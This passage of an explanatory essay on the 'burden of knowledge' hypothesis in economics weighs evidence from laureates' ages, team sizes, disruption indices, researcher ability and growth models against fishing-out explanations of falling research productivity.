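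Eric Gilliam, who writes the newsletter *FreakTakes*, once believed the burden of knowledge hypothesis but now calls it "flimsy" from a historical perspective. He defines it as the claim that scientific ideas become much harder to find as knowledge progresses. This is broader than Jones's claim and would include fishing out. A period in which ideas became easier to find would count against Gilliam's version, but it would be consistent with Jones's if newcomers had less to learn at the time. The economist Noah Smith took from Gilliam (2022), in *When do ideas get easier to find?*, the related lesson that finding new fields matters more than squeezing small gains out of old ones. That is compatible with a burden that falls mainly on people in established fields.

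The main problem for the theory of academic decay is that inventors show some of the same trends. Its defenders could reply that most inventors went to university, so slow or wasteful training there would delay them too, and that the age at first patent may no longer be rising. But poor university training does not easily explain why companies use larger teams, since companies have good reason to avoid paying for people they don't need.

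American doctorates have become shorter since the 1990s even though knowledge kept accumulating. This favors the critics, because universities evidently had some room to shorten degrees. Jones's defenders can reply that students now specialize more or learn more after they graduate, but they would need to show that these changes are large enough to account for the shorter degrees.

### Why beginners can be disruptive

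*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) examined 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020 and found that papers tended to score higher on the disruption index when a larger share of their authors were beginners, defined as people with no earlier publications. This was true in every decade, in all 19 disciplines and for teams of different sizes. If newcomers had to learn a great deal before they could contribute, teams full of beginners should have been at a disadvantage.

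The relationship is weak, with a correlation of 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in how papers rank on disruption. Papers by teams with a higher share of beginners also received fewer citations on average, as one would expect if inexperience were a handicap, but those teams' most disruptive papers were often highly cited. The correlation rose from 0.04 in the 1940s to 0.14 in the 2010s, whereas one might expect a growing burden of knowledge to put beginners at an increasing disadvantage.

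Kamal and Baten suggest that beginners are less attached to accepted ideas. Teams with more beginners cited less popular papers and cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together. The unusual combinations are evidence that does not depend on the disruption index. But citing less popular papers could by itself raise disruption scores, because later authors who cite a paper are less likely to also cite its references if those are obscure.

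A first publication is also a poor measure of training. A doctoral student may have studied for 20 years before publishing anything, and a doctor might write a first paper at 50 after decades of practice. Kamal and Baten acknowledge that they did not separate beginners by age or previous training, so we cannot tell from their results whether people with less knowledge do more original work, only that people who have not yet published do. Beginners may also join projects that are already unusual, instead of making them unusual.

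The burden of knowledge could be large even if beginners are more original. *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (Nautilus, 2026) reports that researchers' work becomes less disruptive as they age. If so, a late start is especially harmful, because it uses up years in which people are most likely to challenge accepted ideas. The finding is harder to reconcile with the view that more training always makes a researcher more creative. Some of what researchers learn may help them reach the frontier of their field but make them less willing to question accepted ideas.

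### How much each cause can explain

Team size is the only trend for which anyone has directly estimated the contribution of accumulated knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues put it at 24 percent, dividing the extra 8 percent growth in Soviet-rich subfields by the total growth of 33 percent. Another method gives a higher estimate. If teams in Soviet-rich subfields had grown only as fast as those in Soviet-poor subfields, they would have averaged 1.65 authors instead of 1.78, a difference equal to about 30 percent of the total increase.

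A quarter to a third is a reasonable guess for the share that accumulated knowledge explains among these mathematicians. The true share could be higher, because the estimate ignores that mathematicians in Soviet-poor subfields also had more to learn over time. It could be lower if competition from Soviet emigrants caused some of the extra growth. There is little basis for applying the estimate to science as a whole. Accumulated knowledge probably explains a smaller share in particle physics or astronomy, where many people share expensive equipment, than in mathematics.

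The evidence can only roughly bound how much accumulated knowledge has lengthened formal education. Accumulated knowledge is a plausible cause of much of the four-year rise in the age at which future laureates finished their highest degree, because the trend was long, covered several fields, and reversed in physics when old theories lost their importance. But about two-thirds of the increase between 1974 and 1994 in the time taken to earn an American doctorate has since disappeared. Unless knowledge became easier to learn, the way universities organized and funded degrees probably caused at least some of that increase.

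Institutions probably explain most of the additional delay after the doctorate. For medical researchers, that delay grew by about five years in less than four decades, more than laureates' formal education lengthened in a century. Researchers must have spent some of this time learning, but competition for jobs and grants more likely explains such a rapid change.

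## How new theories, tools and teaching reduce what must be learned

The amount a newcomer must learn can shrink as well as grow. A better theory may replace several old ones, and a machine may do work that once took years of practice. Jones suggests in his 2005 paper that a scientific revolution might "reset and simplify the knowledge space". He adds that better education could pass knowledge on faster than it accumulates.

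In his model, such a change would mostly make researchers broader, because they spend the same on education however deep their field is. If the depth of knowledge halved, newcomers would spend as much on education as before and master twice as large a share of the field. With the β of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, each would produce about 41 percent more. Better teaching has the same effect, since learning twice as much for the same cost is equivalent to halving the depth.

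Real students may instead use some of the gain to finish training sooner. Physics laureates did their great work at younger ages during the quantum era, which the model, taken literally, doesn't predict. A test for simplification should therefore measure both how long people train and how much of their field they know at the end.

### When a new theory replaces an old one

Some critics of the burden-of-knowledge argument say that progress often makes old knowledge unnecessary, and they often cite astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the planets circled the Earth. To explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, astronomers added epicycles, smaller circles that each planet followed as it traveled around its large one. Fitting these circles to centuries of observations could take a lifetime. In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun at the center and explained the backward motion as an effect of watching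 from a moving Earth. Astronomers who worked on the new system no longer needed the old one, so the critics conclude that an immense burden disappeared almost at once.

Copernicus still assumed that planets moved in circles, so he needed epicycles too. *Maybe Copernicus isn't coming* points out that his model was simpler than earlier ones but less accurate. The great simplification came only in 1609, when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. To do so, he needed the observations that Tycho Brahe had spent decades collecting. Until then, an astronomer who wanted to judge between the Copernican and Ptolemaic systems had to know both.

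People who overthrow a theory usually have to learn it first. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, examine the seven references in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of computing. Turing cited Gödel, Church, Kleene and three textbooks, exactly what any young logician of the time would have cited. He then redefined logic in terms of mechanical procedures. Most people who program computers today have never read any of those works, so the saving went to Turing's successors. (He was only in his early twenties, though, so the old knowledge can't have held him up for long.)

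A scientific revolution can also leave people with more to learn. Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics as the fundamental theory of motion, but Newton's equations are easier to use and nearly exact at everyday speeds, so physics students still learn Newtonian mechanics first and then relativity.

Mathematics has a clearer example of compression, where people keep the old results but need less time to learn them. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi worked only with positive terms, so he sorted linear and quadratic equations into six types, each with its own rule. With modern notation and negative numbers, every quadratic equation can be solved with one formula that a schoolchild can learn in an afternoon.

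### What does not compress

Defenders of the burden-of-knowledge theory reply that the total number of explanations in science keeps growing, even when one of them, such as the theory of the planets, gets shorter. They compare science to a hard drive that stores simulations of everything scientists can explain. A breakthrough like Kepler's compresses some of the files, but scientists keep adding new ones, so the drive will fill up unless they also keep finding ways to compress what is on it.

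This reply assumes that some phenomena have no short explanation. Its defenders cite computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the outcome of some systems can only be found by working through every step. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change color according to the colors of their neighbors. Its rules may take only a few lines to write down, even though nobody can predict the result without running it.

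The example is weaker than it looks, because the burden of knowledge depends on how much a person has to learn, not how long a calculation takes. A student can learn the rules in a minute and leave the steps to a computer. Biology supports the reply better. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and no short law predicts what each one does, because they arose through a long series of evolutionary accidents. Someone who studies a disease therefore has to learn about the relevant genes one by one.

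But no one has to learn everything a society knows. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005), Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, defines a society's knowledge as everything that at least one of its members knows. By this definition, a society can know far more than it used to even if no individual does, as long as people specialize in different things. Mokyr thinks individuals almost certainly do know more than their great-great-grandparents did, because they spend longer in school.

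According to Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), Mokyr grants in his Nobel lecture that individuals may find it harder to master what there is to know, but attributes this to the continued growth of knowledge. Jones could accept this. Mokyr is more optimistic about growth, and whether he is right depends partly on how much researchers lose by being narrow (β in Jones's model). If they lose a lot, people's combined knowledge keeps growing but each specialist has fewer ideas.

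### Tools that people use without understanding them

A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. The critics who cite Copernicus argue that researchers cope with growing knowledge mainly by buying what experts have made, rather than by recruiting experts to their teams. Intel's first microprocessor took several specialists to create, but its users could program it without knowing how to lay out a chip.

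Buying a tool avoids many of the difficulties of teamwork, because the maker and the user don't have to meet, agree on a plan or share the credit. Buying tools also saves a great deal of training. Suppose 1,000 biologists would each need two years of training in optics to build their own microscopes, or 2,000 years in total. If 50 specialists train for six years each and supply everyone else, the total is 300 years.

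One tool can serve many fields. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2017) gives the example of laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy, which quickly identifies the chemical elements in a sample. Archaeologists use it on ancient objects, medical researchers use it on bone and tissue, and geologists use it to analyze rocks on other planets. The sample needs no preparation, so these researchers don't have to learn how to prepare one.

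Mokyr uses cases like this mainly to answer the claim that the easy discoveries are gone. In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) says that science builds "taller and taller ladders" to fruit that was once out of reach. His favorite example is X-ray crystallography, a way of working out how atoms are arranged in a crystal, which has led to more than 20 Nobel Prizes. In Jones's terms, Mokyr is arguing that existing knowledge makes researchers more productive (a high χ), which Jones names as one way to escape slower growth. But the argument doesn't show that newcomers have less to learn, because more powerful science can still take longer to master.

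Tools replace understanding best when the task is routine and the method is stable. In 1976 Bradford published a method for measuring the amount of protein in a sample, which biologists can follow without knowing the chemistry behind it. Li and colleagues note that the paper is still among the most cited in molecular biology, and they see its long dominance as a sign that scientists seldom replace established work. But a method that lasts for 50 years is convenient for people learning the subject, because they don't have to retrain.

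Scientists who don't understand how a tool works can't change it when they need to. Early microscopes blurred specimens and distorted their colors, and a naturalist who knew no optics could neither correct these faults nor be sure which details were real. Joseph Jackson Lister, the father of the surgeon Joseph Lister, solved the problem in 1830 with a new lens. Mokyr credits the lens with letting biologists see cells and bacteria clearly, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease. Eric Betzig and Stefan Hell won a Nobel Prize in 2014 for microscopes that show much finer detail than ordinary light microscopes can. Improving microscopes in these ways requires people who understand both optics and what biologists want to see.

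Tools also help people carry out ideas more than they help people come up with them. A biologist who can operate a microscope but knows no optics can't combine optics with other knowledge to form a new idea. In the earlier example, an idea that needs 0.6 of the circle of knowledge takes three researchers who each know a quarter of the circle. If tools supply 0.2, people have to cover only 0.4, so two researchers are enough. But neither has more ideas than before, because neither knows more.

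Some tools add to what people must learn. Computers let scientists simulate processes too complex to work out by hand, but Mokyr notes that they have also created new computational fields. Many newcomers now have to learn programming as well as the science.

### Textbooks, search and the cost of access

Mokyr's explanation of how societies cope with growing knowledge emphasizes access costs, meaning what it takes to find and obtain something that another person already knows. In the eighteenth century, people measured and tabulated the properties of materials long before they understood them, and recorded which mixtures, temperatures and fertilizers worked. *When Knowledge Was Spread Around, So Was Prosperity* describes his view that this cataloging of craft practice spread the best methods, through what he calls "search engines" such as Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. Econlib summarizes his broader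 argument that new institutions expanded society's knowledge and also made it easier for engineers and businessmen to use.

Online search has made information much easier still to find, but it hasn't made people understand things faster. Search is most useful to people who already know what to ask. An engineer can look up the melting point of an alloy in seconds, but one who knows no metallurgy may never suspect that the alloy is the problem. For the same reason, people are more likely to invent something by combining two facts they already know than two facts they would have to look up.

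Textbooks and review articles reduce what a newcomer must learn more than search tools do, because their authors decide what can be skipped. Li and colleagues cite research by McMahan and McFarland, who found that review articles can reduce citations to the papers they cover. Many readers evidently rely on the summary instead, which saves time but may leave out assumptions or awkward results that would have led them to question the accepted view.

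### Faster teaching and earlier specialization

Jones says the speed at which education transfers knowledge is of first-order importance for growth. He says it depends on choices such as teachers' pay, curriculum design and whether students need a liberal arts education, though he expects human physiology to limit it. But he does not measure how much faster students learn now than they used to. Mokyr's hopes are mostly for the future, when software might choose the best material for each student.

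In the earlier worked example, if knowledge deepens quickly (a δ of 1.5), the amount students learn for a given effort would have to grow by about 0.8 percent a year, doubling every 87 years, just to stop their expertise from narrowing. Canceling the burden completely would require growth of 1.6 percent a year, doubling every 43 years. These rates are modest by the standards of manufacturing, but nobody has shown that teaching can sustain them for a century.

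American doctorates have become shorter since the 1990s, but this would be evidence of faster learning only if graduates still know as much as their predecessors did.

Teachers can save some time by abandoning the order in which people made discoveries. Physics students learn mechanics in modern notation, without working through Newton's geometric proofs, and biology students can learn about DNA before they read Darwin. But once teachers find a good order, reordering the material again will save much less.

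Students could also specialize earlier. Mokyr cites a 2017 paper by the economist Titan Alon, who links part of the growth in American inequality to the decline of high schools in the 1970s, when they downgraded vocational education and phased out specialization before college. Mokyr thinks these changes would be fairly easy to reverse. Alon's paper is about wages, so it offers little evidence on whether early specialists make better scientists.

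Earlier specialization would only postpone the problem. Even if students who began their specialty two years sooner also became inventors two years sooner, the gain would be gone in about 30 years if the age at first patent kept rising as fast as it did in Jones's data. Students would also learn less about other subjects, and a 16-year-old may choose the wrong field.

### How often large simplifications happen

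A rough estimate from patents is that depth grew by 9 to 21 percent a decade, even with the benefit of any new theories, tools and teaching methods that reached inventors in those years. At those rates, depth doubles about every 36 to 80 years. To keep it level, a field would need an additional revolution that often, each halving what newcomers had to learn.

Revolutions on that scale seem rarer. The dip in the ages of physics laureates is the only visible reset in physics, chemistry and medicine over about a hundred years. The discovery of DNA's structure gave biologists a common account of heredity, but it also opened an enormous new subject. In astronomy, more than 1,400 years passed between Ptolemy and Kepler. There may have been more simplifications than these examples suggest, since a change that transforms one narrow specialty would hardly affect the average age in a whole field.

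Li and colleagues looked for replacement on a much larger scale, in 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024. They concluded that most research extends dominant ideas instead of displacing them. They also found that papers about methods displace earlier work more often than papers about theories do. If they are right, new techniques may reduce what newcomers must learn more often than the rare revolutions in theory that Kuhn described.

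Their evidence relies on the disputed disruption index, and Lingfei Wu, one of the three, is among its main defenders. Citations are also a poor guide to what people have to learn, because an idea can disappear from reference lists while students spend as long on it as ever. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that scientists stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted, which he called "obliteration by incorporation". Physicists seldom cite Newton, for example, but they all had to learn his laws.

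Scientists also cannot produce a simplification whenever they need one. *Maybe Copernicus isn't coming* warns that some complicated models have no simpler replacement, so time spent looking for one is wasted. Even where a simpler model exists, people may find it sooner by patiently improving the complicated one. Kepler, for example, could not have found his ellipses without Tycho's laborious measurements.

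### How to tell whether simplification keeps pace

If simplification kept pace with the accumulation of knowledge, the time needed to master a given share of a field would not rise. Mathematics would be a good place to check. American doctorates in the subject take no longer than they did in 1974, although mathematicians have proved a vast number of theorems since. If new graduates know as large a share of the subject as graduates did then, better theories and teaching have offset that growth. Otherwise, graduates have simply become more specialized.

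Economists could estimate that share by calculating the proportion of topics in mathematics on which young mathematicians publish alone. They would need to classify topics the same way throughout the period, because a change in classification could look like a change in what people know.

Changing fields should also become easier if newcomers have less to learn. The growing pivot penalty suggests that it has become harder, but an experiment would test this more directly. Researchers could ask graduate students to learn enough of a neighboring field to reproduce one of its recent results, and record how many hours they need. They could repeat this every ten years, each time using results from the previous few years.

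## How much of the fall in output per researcher it explains

Longer training and narrower expertise should both lower the average researcher's output. Output per researcher in the United States fell by between two-thirds and 95 percent over the twentieth century, depending on the measure. Nobody has separated the effect of the burden of knowledge from that of fishing out, in which the easiest discoveries are made first, so the burden could explain anywhere from a small part of the fall to most of it.

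### The size of the fall

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of a technology by what they call the effective number of researchers. This is research spending divided by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. A company that spends $10 million on research when such men earn $100,000 a year counts as having 100 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

The number of researchers needed to sustain the same rate of progress in computer chips has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, which means that research productivity in that field has fallen by about 94 percent. It has fallen somewhat more slowly in the American economy as a whole. EdCentral quotes Bloom's group as saying that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

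Growth per researcher has fallen in other rich countries too. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, found that the number of researchers in 18 of them doubled between 1980 and 2010. Productivity growth stayed at about 1 percent a year until 2000 and then dropped, so growth per researcher fell by more than half.

### Objections to the measure

One objection is that percentages exaggerate the decline, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why they should be the benchmark. Suppose productivity rises from 100 to 102 in one year and, much later, from 300 to 306 in one year. Growth is 2 percent both times, but the second gain is three times as large. If the number of researchers rose from 10 to 60 in the meantime, percentage growth per researcher fell to a sixth of its earlier level, while the absolute gain per researcher only halved. Percentage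 growth is the right measure of what it takes to keep growth steady, but the absolute gain is a better guide to how much each researcher contributes.

Ekerdt and Wu object to Bloom's method of dividing research spending by average wages. If universities admit more people and the average graduate becomes less able, the average wage will be lower than it would otherwise have been, so the same spending will seem to buy more researchers. The method therefore comes close to counting researchers without adjusting for changes in their ability.

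A third objection is that companies may be getting as many ideas for their money as before. According to EIG, an American research organization, the economist Teresa Fort and her coauthors examined more than four decades of data on companies' research spending, patents and growth. They found that ideas per research dollar have not fallen and may have risen, and that companies still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to. These findings are hard to reconcile with the results for chips. But patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since the patent office may have become more lenient, and an average patent today may contain a smaller advance than one from 1980.

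### The loss from later starts

The best-known estimate of how much the burden explains is in Benjamin Jones's *Age and Great Invention*. Jones finds that later career starts reduced lifetime innovation potential by 30 percent, and he calls this loss "nearly half" of the twentieth-century decline in individual research productivity.

He works out the overall decline from two figures. The number of research workers in the United States grew about 19-fold during the century, according to data that he spliced together from the economist Fritz Machlup and the National Science Foundation. Income per person, which he uses as a stand-in for productivity, grew by 1.8 percent a year and so rose sixfold. The average worker's yearly contribution to productivity is

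gA / L

where g is the growth rate, A is the level of productivity and L is the number of research workers. With g constant, a worker in 2000 contributed 6/19, or 32 percent, of what a worker contributed in 1900. Jones rounds this to 30 percent, which makes the fall 70 percent, and 30 is nearly half of 70.

The effects of later starts and the other causes multiply, so each one's share of the fall depends on which is counted first. If later starts are counted first, they reduce output from 100 to 70, and everything else reduces it from 70 to 32. Later starts then account for 30 of the 68 points lost, or 44 percent. If everything else is counted first, it reduces output from 100 to 45, and later starts reduce it from 45 to 32, which is only 13 points, or about a fifth of the loss.

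Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln(0.70) / ln(0.32) = 0.36 / 1.14 = 31 percent

By this calculation, later starts explain a little under a third of the fall in output per researcher. They explain only 12 percent of the fall in research productivity as Bloom's group defines it, which is growth per worker. That measure fell 95 percent, to 1/19 of its earlier level, because growth held steady while the number of workers grew to 19 times its earlier level.

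Even 31 percent may be too high, because Jones compares a loss over a lifetime with a fall in yearly output per worker. Suppose researchers have one idea a year and retire at 63. If they start at 31 instead of 23, their lifetime total falls from 40 ideas to 32. Output per working researcher is still one idea a year, though, since students do not count as workers. The delay lowers output per worker only if the lost years would have been unusually productive, or if people are on a research payroll while still learning, as postdocs are.

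The estimate also leaves out anything that affects researchers of all ages equally. Innovation potential is based on comparing people of different ages in the same year, so it does not show whether a 45-year-old in 2000 was as productive as one in 1900. Jones acknowledges that narrower expertise and a shrinking supply of easy discoveries could explain more of the decline.

### The loss from narrower expertise

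Jones's 2005 paper cites earlier findings that patents per research worker fell over time, both across countries and within American manufacturing industries. He attributes the decline to narrower expertise, which makes individuals less productive and forces them into larger teams.

The growth of teams suggests roughly how large this effect could be. The average patent team grew from 1.70 to 2.25 people between 1975 and 1999, which would have reduced patents per inventor by 24 percent if inventors took part in the same number of projects each year as before. In Jones's formal model, however, partners help instantly and at no cost, so larger teams do not by themselves reduce the number of inventions. The 24 percent applies only if working on a colleague's idea takes as much time as working on one's own.

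In the model, narrower expertise itself lowers output per researcher. Suppose β, the value of breadth, is 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, and expertise narrowed throughout the twentieth century as fast as it did among inventors after 1975. If breadth fell by 6 percent a decade, as fast as inventors' likelihood of switching fields did, output per researcher would have dropped by 27 percent. Together with later starts, that would explain 58 percent of the fall that Jones calculated. If breadth fell by 15 percent a decade, as the growth of teams implied, narrower expertise and later starts would explain the whole fall.

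These figures extrapolate a trend of about two decades to a whole century and use an illustrative value of β, so they are not estimates. They do show that the burden could in principle account for the entire fall in absolute output per researcher, and that narrower expertise, which economists have hardly measured, could matter more than later starts.

### A larger and less selective workforce

Ekerdt and Wu explain the fall differently, by a decline in researchers' average ability. In their November 2024 draft, they calculate that the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that researchers' share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the most able people were already doing research in 1960, later recruits would have lowered the average, and output per researcher would have fallen even if discoveries had become no harder and nobody had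 more to learn.

Ekerdt and Wu infer research ability from earnings because nobody can observe it directly. In their model, people differ in general ability and in their talent for research and for other graduate jobs. Each person decides whether to go to college and then whether to become a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu look for the mix of abilities that best reproduces how many people made each choice and what they earned.

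Two patterns in the data suggest that new researchers were less able than existing ones. The spread of researchers' earnings widened after 1960, as one would expect if less able people were joining. In surveys from the 2010s, people who left research had been earning less than those who stayed. If people who leave resemble those who almost chose another career, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

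The estimated fall in average ability is 49 percent between 1960 and 2017 in the 2024 draft, and 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021 in the 2026 appendix. For 1970 to 2021, the baseline estimate is 37.6 percent, and a version that attributes all differences between immigrants and people born in the United States to ability gives 31.7 percent. Nearly all of the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. Researchers have become a smaller share of graduates, which by itself would have made them a slightly more select group.

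Test scores support the idea. Ekerdt and Wu compared two groups of Americans, whom government surveys began following in 1979 and 1997. Among scientists and engineers, aptitude test scores were lower and more spread out in the later group, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Their draft also cites a Danish study, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded doctoral programs in 2002.

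The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. It depends heavily on how much the spread of earnings widened, and Ekerdt and Wu assume that the mix of abilities in the population stayed the same. If employers began to pay more for talent, earnings would also spread out, and this could wrongly appear in the model as a decline in ability. Older researchers collecting income from past successes could have the same effect, but Ekerdt and Wu found a similar widening among researchers aged 35 and under.

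### Whether the two explanations add up

Researchers can be less able than their predecessors and also have more to learn, so both explanations can be true, and their effects should multiply. With steady growth, a sixfold increase in researchers means that growth per researcher fell to a sixth. Measured in logarithms, a 49 percent fall in ability explains 38 percent of that decline. If later starts reduced output at an even rate through the century and kept doing so until 2017, they lowered it by 18 percent over the same 57 years, which explains another 11 percent of the decline. Together the two would account for about half of it, and narrower expertise, fishing out and other causes would account for the rest.

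This sum probably counts some of the burden twice. Long training drives some talented people into other careers, and Ekerdt and Wu would record their absence as lower average ability among researchers. A deeper field may also hurt slow learners more than fast ones. That would widen the gap in their earnings, which would also look like a change in ability. Ekerdt and Wu's patent data have a similar problem. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu suggest that lower ability is the reason, but acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could contribute.

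The two estimates also cover different groups, since Jones studied Nobel laureates and famous inventors while Ekerdt and Wu studied everyone in research. Hiring less able researchers lowers average ability without making the best researchers any worse, so it cannot explain why great innovators start later.

The burden of knowledge can keep increasing for as long as knowledge gets deeper, even after researchers' share of the workforce stops growing and their average ability stops falling as a result.

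### The decline in disruption

Much of the original decline in the disruption index came from faulty records, which weakens it as separate evidence that researchers achieve less. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, a bug in the plotting software left every paper and patent with the maximum score of 1 out of the charts of how scores were distributed. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst's group found that the bug hid 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, which still counted toward the averages. Excluding them from the averages almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

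In the data that Holst's group could check, most of the works with the maximum score had no recorded references. The group looked up 100 such papers and 100 such patents and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

Park and colleagues concede the plotting error but reply that the critics' data were worse. Only 48 of the 100 papers were in the database Park's group used, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly. The critics' data also included millions of editorials, letters and books, among them 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's series, which would not be expected to cite research.

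When Park's group reran the critics' statistical model on the original data, the average paper's score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel Prize (0.131). But it is less than a quarter of the drop the 2023 paper reported for the physical sciences, from 0.36 to zero. Both groups seem to be right in part, since a decline remains, as Park's group says, but the original averages greatly overstated it, as Holst's group says.

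*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critics had changed their title to the more cautious claim that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline, according to VUB (2026), their university in Brussels.

Longer reference lists may also lower disruption scores. Park's group cites an analysis of 114 million papers that still found a decline after allowing for citation inflation and missing references. The group also notes that disruption has risen in some young or fast-changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. A fault in the index that lowered every score would not easily explain those increases.

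Even an accurate index would not measure output per researcher, because it is an average over papers. If scientists published as many disruptive papers as before but added many minor ones, the average would fall even though nobody had become less productive.

### Why the totals do not isolate the burden

Rising disruption in young fields could be explained by the burden of knowledge, because newcomers there have little to learn, or equally well by fishing out, because the easy discoveries are still available. Every estimate that starts from total output has the same ambiguity.

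Growth economists often write the production of new ideas as

new ideas = A^φ · Z

where A is existing knowledge and Z is the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability. The exponent φ (phi, which here has nothing to do with the risk of death in Jones's model) combines every way in which existing knowledge helps or hinders research. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that φ would be −0.8 for the United States between 1960 and 2017 if ability had not changed.

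Ignoring crowding, the corresponding exponent in Jones's model is χ − β(δ − 1/ε). It equals −0.8 if χ is −0.8 (strong fishing out) and researchers' breadth stays constant. It also equals −0.8 if χ is zero (no net fishing out), β is 0.5, ε is 2 and δ is 2.1 (knowledge deepens quickly). As in the earlier worked example, data on breadth can distinguish the two cases but data on total output cannot.

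In the second case, breadth falls by two-thirds every time productivity doubles, while in the first it does not fall. Patent data suggest that breadth has fallen, which counts against a pure fishing-out account. To calculate how much of the decline the burden of knowledge explains, economists would have to estimate β, for instance by comparing the output of equally able researchers in the same field who differ only in how much of it they know.

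## Whether human-only research must slow or stop

The claim that research is self-limiting can mean three different things. The mildest is that progress needs ever more researchers to keep its pace. A stronger claim is that the growth rate falls toward zero, although knowledge still grows without bound. The strongest is that knowledge approaches a ceiling. The last two are easy to confuse because the growth rate falls in both. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on grows by a smaller percentage at each step but has no limit, while 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2.

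In Benjamin Jones's model, the outcome depends mainly on whether the number of researchers grows, stays constant or shrinks.

### More, the same or fewer researchers

Jones's growth formula covers only an economy that grows at a steady rate. Combining the parts of his model gives a more general equation for how fast productivity, X, rises:

dX/dt = A · X^(1−κ) · L^(1−σ)

L is the number of researchers, σ measures how much they duplicate one another's work, and A is a constant. The exponent κ (kappa) is the denominator of Jones's growth formula:

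κ = 1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)

κ combines fishing out, which lowers χ, with the burden of knowledge, which raises δ. If κ is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep productivity growing at the same percentage rate forever. If κ is 1.5, as in the worked example where expertise narrows, each doubling of productivity cuts the growth rate they can achieve by about 65 percent.

The equation is approximate because it assumes that breadth falls by δ − 1/ε percent when productivity rises 1 percent, as it does under steady growth. This requires lifetime incomes to rise in step with productivity, which is roughly true as long as growth changes slowly. After a sudden change, many researchers would still have the breadth that suited earlier conditions.

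The table applies the equation to the worked example, in which productivity is at first growing by 0.53 percent a year.

| Number of researchers | Productivity | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | Grows at a steady rate | Doubles every 130 years |
| Stays constant | Grows without bound, but ever more slowly | Doubles after about 230 years, then after another 650, then after another 1,830 |
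| Shrinks 1% a year | Approaches a ceiling | Levels off 59% above its starting point |

When the number of researchers grows, research limits itself only mildly. Productivity growth never slows, but sustaining the same rate takes 3.7 times as many researchers each time productivity doubles.

When the number is constant, X^κ rises by the same amount every year, so X eventually rises roughly as t^(1/κ), where t is time. Doubling X multiplies X^κ by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so each doubling takes about 2.8 times as long as the last. Productivity would still become a hundred times as high, but only after about 125,000 years.

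The burden of knowledge causes only part of this slowdown. If knowledge got no deeper (a δ of zero), κ would be 0.75 in the example, and each doubling would still take 1.7 times as long as the last.

In Benjamin Jones's full model, people would also leave research as ideas became harder to produce, until reduced crowding restored researchers' incomes. Crowding is weak in the worked example, so more than 99 percent of researchers would have left by the time productivity doubled. Progress would still have no ceiling, but it would be far slower than in the table. The table therefore describes a society that keeps paying for research after it stops being profitable, as governments and universities often do.

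### A shrinking population

Exponential decline produces a ceiling because it limits the total amount of research that people will ever do. If 100 researchers shrink in number by 1 percent a year, they and all their successors will work about 10,000 years between them, as much as a constant 100 would work in a century. In the equation, productivity approaches

X₀ · (1 + κg₀ / ((1 − σ)η))^(1/κ)

where X₀ is its starting level, g₀ is its starting growth rate and η (eta) is the rate at which the number of researchers shrinks. If they shrink by 0.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, productivity levels off at about 2.1 times its starting level instead of 1.6 times.

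The burden lowers this ceiling but does not create it. Even if κ were zero, meaning that existing knowledge helped researchers enough to offset both the burden and fishing out, productivity would level off at less than twice its starting level.

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the growth theorist Charles Jones (2022) reaches the same conclusion with a simpler model. It uses a single exponent, which plays the same role as κ, to describe how progress gets harder. From the case studies by Bloom's group, he puts the exponent at between 2 and 3, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If income starts out growing by 1 percent a year and population starts out shrinking at the same rate, long-run income ends up only 60 to 90 percent higher than today. With an exponent of zero, it would be 170 percent higher but would still level off. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet"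 result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

An exponent between 2 and 3 also means that if the number of researchers stayed constant, each doubling would take four to eight times as long as the last, a sharper slowdown than in the worked example. But the exponent reflects everything that makes progress harder, so it does not show how much of the slowdown would come from the burden of knowledge.

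Population decline is a realistic possibility. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and the 2019 United Nations figures that Charles Jones cites were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. Because ideas spread between countries, the relevant population is the total across all the countries that produce them.

Population decline is much less certain to continue for centuries. Charles Jones mentions that groups with large families could become a growing share of the population, and that births might recover as the status of women improves. In his model where people choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best policies early enough can return to lasting growth, but one that waits too long can remain stuck in decline even if it then adopts them.

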